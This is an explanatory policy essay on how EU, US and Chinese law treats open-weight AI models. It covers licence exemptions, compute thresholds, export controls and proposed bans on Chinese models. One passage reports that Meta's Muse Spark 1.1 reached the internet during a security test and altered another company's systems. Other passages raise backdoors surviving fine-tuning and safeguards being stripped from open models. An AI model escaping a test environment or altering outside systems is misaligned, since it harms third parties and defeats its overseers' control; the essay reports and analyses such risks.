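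To get the exemption, a developer must let everyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. Under the guidelines, the licence may require users to credit the author and may include some narrow safety restrictions that are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, restricts companies above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it.

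The exemption also doesn't apply if the developer charges for the model. Giving the weights away for small-scale use but charging larger users counts as charging. Selling optional hosting or support doesn't, as long as people can get and use the same model freely without it.

| Commission's test | Release under plain MIT | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone may access, use, modify and distribute the model | yes | no, because large hosts need a separate agreement for commercial use |
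| No charge for the model itself | yes, if the full model is free to download | no, if the agreements require payment |
| Weights, architecture and usage information public | depends on what the developer publishes | probably yes |
| No systemic risk | depends on the model | probably not |

Plain MIT therefore passes the test for licences, since its only condition is including the notice. Kimi K3's licence fails because of its condition for hosts. Its requirement to display the model's name might have passed as a form of attribution if it applied to everyone, but the user threshold makes that doubtful.

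Models with systemic risk get no exemption under any licence. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight that the model uses, and Kimi K3 uses about 103 billion weights per token. It would therefore cross the line at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 103 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 16 trillion. Moonshot trained its much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens a year earlier, so K3 is very probably over the threshold. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion weights per token and would need about 40 trillion tokens to reach it, despite its 816 billion weights in total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

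Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Openness makes a model easier to inspect, which is a reason to require less paperwork, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous. According to the Act's recitals, developers may also find these duties harder to carry out after an open release. A developer that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

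### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model can become a "provider" under the AI Act, meaning the party responsible for putting the model on the market. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for the computing used in the modification at a third of that used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

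If the German company fine-tuned GLM-5.2 on 100 million tokens of medical text, the training would take about 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or about one seventy-fifth of the lower threshold. Even this overstates the work, because it assumes the model uses all 744 billion of its weights for each token. A company that did exceed the threshold would have to document only its own changes, including the new training data.

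The company could therefore be liable to the patient as a manufacturer without having any duties as a model provider. The Act also has rules for complete AI systems, which are stricter for high-risk uses. An open-source licence doesn't exempt high-risk systems from these rules. A medicine adviser that legally counts as a medical device could be high-risk. The duties for such products won't apply until 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

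### State laws in the United States

No US federal law sets comparable duties for open-weight developers, but three states have passed laws for developers of models trained with the most computing power. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

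SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It treats a model as deployed when the developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, so an open-weight release plainly counts. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report when it releases a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. With published weights, however, the developer would never learn of many incidents.

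New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027 and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit would at least give an outsider a chance to object before the developer publishes weights, which it can't take back.

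These laws probably do not cover most open-weight models now. By the same arithmetic as before, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁶ operations. That is far more than developers are known to use, although the estimate leaves out some computing for reinforcement learning. A company such as Meta may still have to publish a framework because of other models it has trained. Any of the three laws would also be difficult to enforce against a developer with no American office.

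The laws don't apply to people who only download and run a model. It is less clear whether they apply to fine-tuners, because SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training together with that used for later modifications. Read literally, this could make a bank a frontier developer if it lightly fine-tuned a model whose training had already used more than 10²⁶ operations. A more sensible reading would count only the bank's own training, but a very large company might want the state to confirm this. Either way, the revenue limit exempts small fine-tuners from most of the duties.

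### US export controls and published weights

American export rules cover technology and software as well as goods, but they generally don't apply to anything already published. The MIT licence fits that exclusion well because it lets anyone pass copies on.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule excluded published models, so many open-weight models would have escaped it "depending on the terms of their license". According to National Law Review, models derived from published weights were also exempt unless the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. The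 threshold for closed models would also have risen whenever someone published the weights of a more heavily trained model.

The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May. Seven Republican senators had warned that it would drive other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The exclusion for published technology existed before the rule and remained after it was scrapped.

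Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only "at the right chokepoints". The clearest chokepoint is before publication, while the developer has the only copies of the weights. In June 2026, officials used export controls to restrict two hosted Anthropic models, so they could presumably try to stop an American company from uploading weights they considered dangerous.

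Regulators might have to change the export rules before they could control published weights. As a precedent, the rules already control some published encryption software and certain gun-making files posted online. Extending these controls to weights would face a constitutional challenge from developers who regard publication as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

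The rules can also still apply to private derivatives. If an American company fine-tunes GLM-5.2 and doesn't publish the result, sending that version to Iran or to a company under sanctions could require a government licence, even though anyone in Iran can download the original.

The US government can also restrict the computing power needed to train or run a large model. On 16 November 2026 it issued rules, effective immediately, on remote access to advanced American chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil will also involve extra licensing. These rules may slow development of the next Kimi model, but they don't affect a copy of Kimi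 K3 on a server in Ohio.

### The American debate over Chinese models

US export controls govern what leaves the country, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. So the debate in 2026 was mostly about whether Americans should be able to download, host and buy these models.

Days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios reported that the administration was reviving a push to ban leading Chinese models over cybersecurity concerns. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, pointed out that such a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. Officials had narrower options. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It had also considered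 an official warning against using the models, restrictions under supply-chain rules, and use of the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

The Entity List mainly restricts what people send to a listed company. Listing Moonshot wouldn't by itself make existing copies of Kimi K3 illegal, but it could disrupt contracts and technical cooperation. In July, Uren wrote that the administration "seems certain" to list some Chinese technology companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by 15 October, the administration had listed no open-weight developer over the distillation allegations. The Commerce Department had already listed Z.ai in January 2025, under the name Zhipu, but American companies such as Hugging Face still used GLM-5.2.

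Congress focused on what the government buys. In a letter on 29 July, Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, asked the commerce secretary for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models. The Pentagon had already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek. Cotton was particularly worried that defence companies write software with Cursor, whose coding model was built from Kimi. He argued that audits can't reliably rule out backdoors.

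The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the US House on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to ban models associated with ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai), Moonshot and Alibaba. Neither proposal was law when Zhou described them in mid-October.

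The Senate text also covers "derivative models", which it defines broadly enough to include fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. The software company that fine-tuned GLM-5.2 on contracts could therefore lose the Pentagon as a customer. So could a company that trained its own weights on GLM-5.2's answers, even though the MIT licence sets no conditions on doing so. Suppliers would need to know which models every model they use was derived from, but fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face name a base model.

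On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report that compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked, and taxpayers later paid to remove it. The recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models are in use.

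The comparison is reasonable as a warning about dependence. But telephone equipment is built into physical networks and needs its supplier's support, while a company can run GLM-5.2 without any connection to Z.ai and can often replace it with another model. Switching is harder for a firm that has spent a year fine-tuning it, and a backdoor could survive that fine-tuning.

### The voluntary review leaves out open weights

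The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, agreed in the summer of 2026, apparently doesn't apply to open weights. Companies can submit closed models to the government before release. The White House didn't plan to publish the text, but Axios learned from sources that it explicitly rules out being read as a restriction on open models after their release. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

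The government does sometimes test open models. CAISI and its British counterpart examined Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released. But a developer that plans to publish its weights is apparently under less pressure to cooperate than one that keeps them private. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. The campaign mainly opposed a possible ban on Chinese models.

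### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has its own reasons to restrict open weights. In August, Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping had called for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same speech, and concluded that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance them.

On 16 October, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by China's commerce and science ministries, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. In the meantime, companies have to register before exporting a listed technology, which includes licensing it for use abroad.

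The draft is much less restrictive for open weights than the rumours in July suggested. It excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Companies that open-source a listed AI technology in future would get an automatic licence almost as soon as they file, according to the commerce ministry's spokesperson. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but giving foreign customers API access to it would not. A company could often get an automatic licence to install the model on its own cloud abroad.

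Other, stricter parts of the draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws, which could matter for models as good at hacking as K3.1 Pro. The draft would also ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The article relays a report, posted by an account linked to the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could release models openly and license them overseas.

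The registration form has fields for the recipient, the destination country and the expected value of the deal. None of these has an obvious answer for a model released under the MIT licence, because it is offered free to anyone in any country.

The ministries don't appear to have adopted a final list by early December. Open releases continued, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the interim registration rule was in force. Existing copies also look safe under the draft. Kimi K3, for example, has been publicly available since 27 July (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*). The main risk to users is that Beijing later makes approval of the licence less automatic. They would then keep the models they have but might not get future ones.

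### Should the law restrict release, hosting or use?

The case for restricting release starts from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. *Beyond the Binary* argues that current governance frameworks aren't equipped for this. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, which disclosed in August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the model's successor, and MacCarthy says it makes no sense to excuse that model from tests because of a business decision to release it. This is convincing as far as testing goes, since a planned release is, if anything, a reason to test more.

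Critics reply that people can strip the safeguards from an open model in minutes, so reviewers would be examining a different model from the one criminals use. Reviewers can respond by testing a version with its refusals already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judging the release by what that version can do. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that fine-tuning and distillation can remove safeguards from closed models too. This is only partly right, because the provider of a closed model can refuse to run the fine-tuning, and distillation leaves the original model's safeguards in place.

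MacCarthy would also ban models that fail the review, and enforce the ban through download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He compares it to gun laws, which work well enough even though some criminals still get guns. Opponents answer that the weights would spread worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding American companies.

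Who is right depends largely on the size of the model. Hardly anyone can afford the hardware for Kimi K3, so a ban on hosting would put it out of reach of most people in the United States, though foreign hosts and well-funded attackers would still have it. But a rule for cloud companies would barely affect someone who had already downloaded a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Small models also keep improving, so restricting hosting gives only temporary control.

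Opponents of restrictions raise good objections. Nearly 200 American start-ups warned that broad restrictions would raise their development costs and strengthen the companies that sell closed models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States probably wouldn't slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to a copy on an American company's own servers, a version that a US start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The Senate's definition of derivative models answers part of that question, but only for the Pentagon, and it creates a duty to trace a model's ancestry, which many suppliers couldn't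 meet.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and recognise that the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act. MacCarthy, who wants far more regulation, would rely on some of the same companies. Without banning any model, a law could require hosts to keep records, respond to abuse reports and filter the most dangerous requests. Such a law would push some users to run models themselves, without monitoring, but most people who want a very large model can't do that.

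Restrictions on use are easiest to justify when a government applies them to its own systems, since any customer may choose its suppliers. A general ban on private use would be harder to defend and enforce. It would also have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it suffered. Laws against hacking and fraud already apply to anyone who commits those crimes with an open-weight model, whatever its licence permits.

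Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban in July and favoured targeted controls based on what a model can do and how likely people are to misuse it. Anthropic competes with open-weight models and could gain from such controls. But when the concern is misuse, a test based on capability makes more sense than one based on nationality, because a model that can break into a company's network is equally dangerous wherever it was developed. Nationality is more relevant to backdoors, because that risk depends on whether the developer can be trusted.

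Either kind of test is hard to apply to a developer that uploads its weights from abroad. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States and China to cooperate on narrow shared dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He would also make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States. This condition would give Moonshot and Z.ai a commercial reason to submit to testing, but it would have less influence on a developer that gives its weights away and doesn't need American customers.
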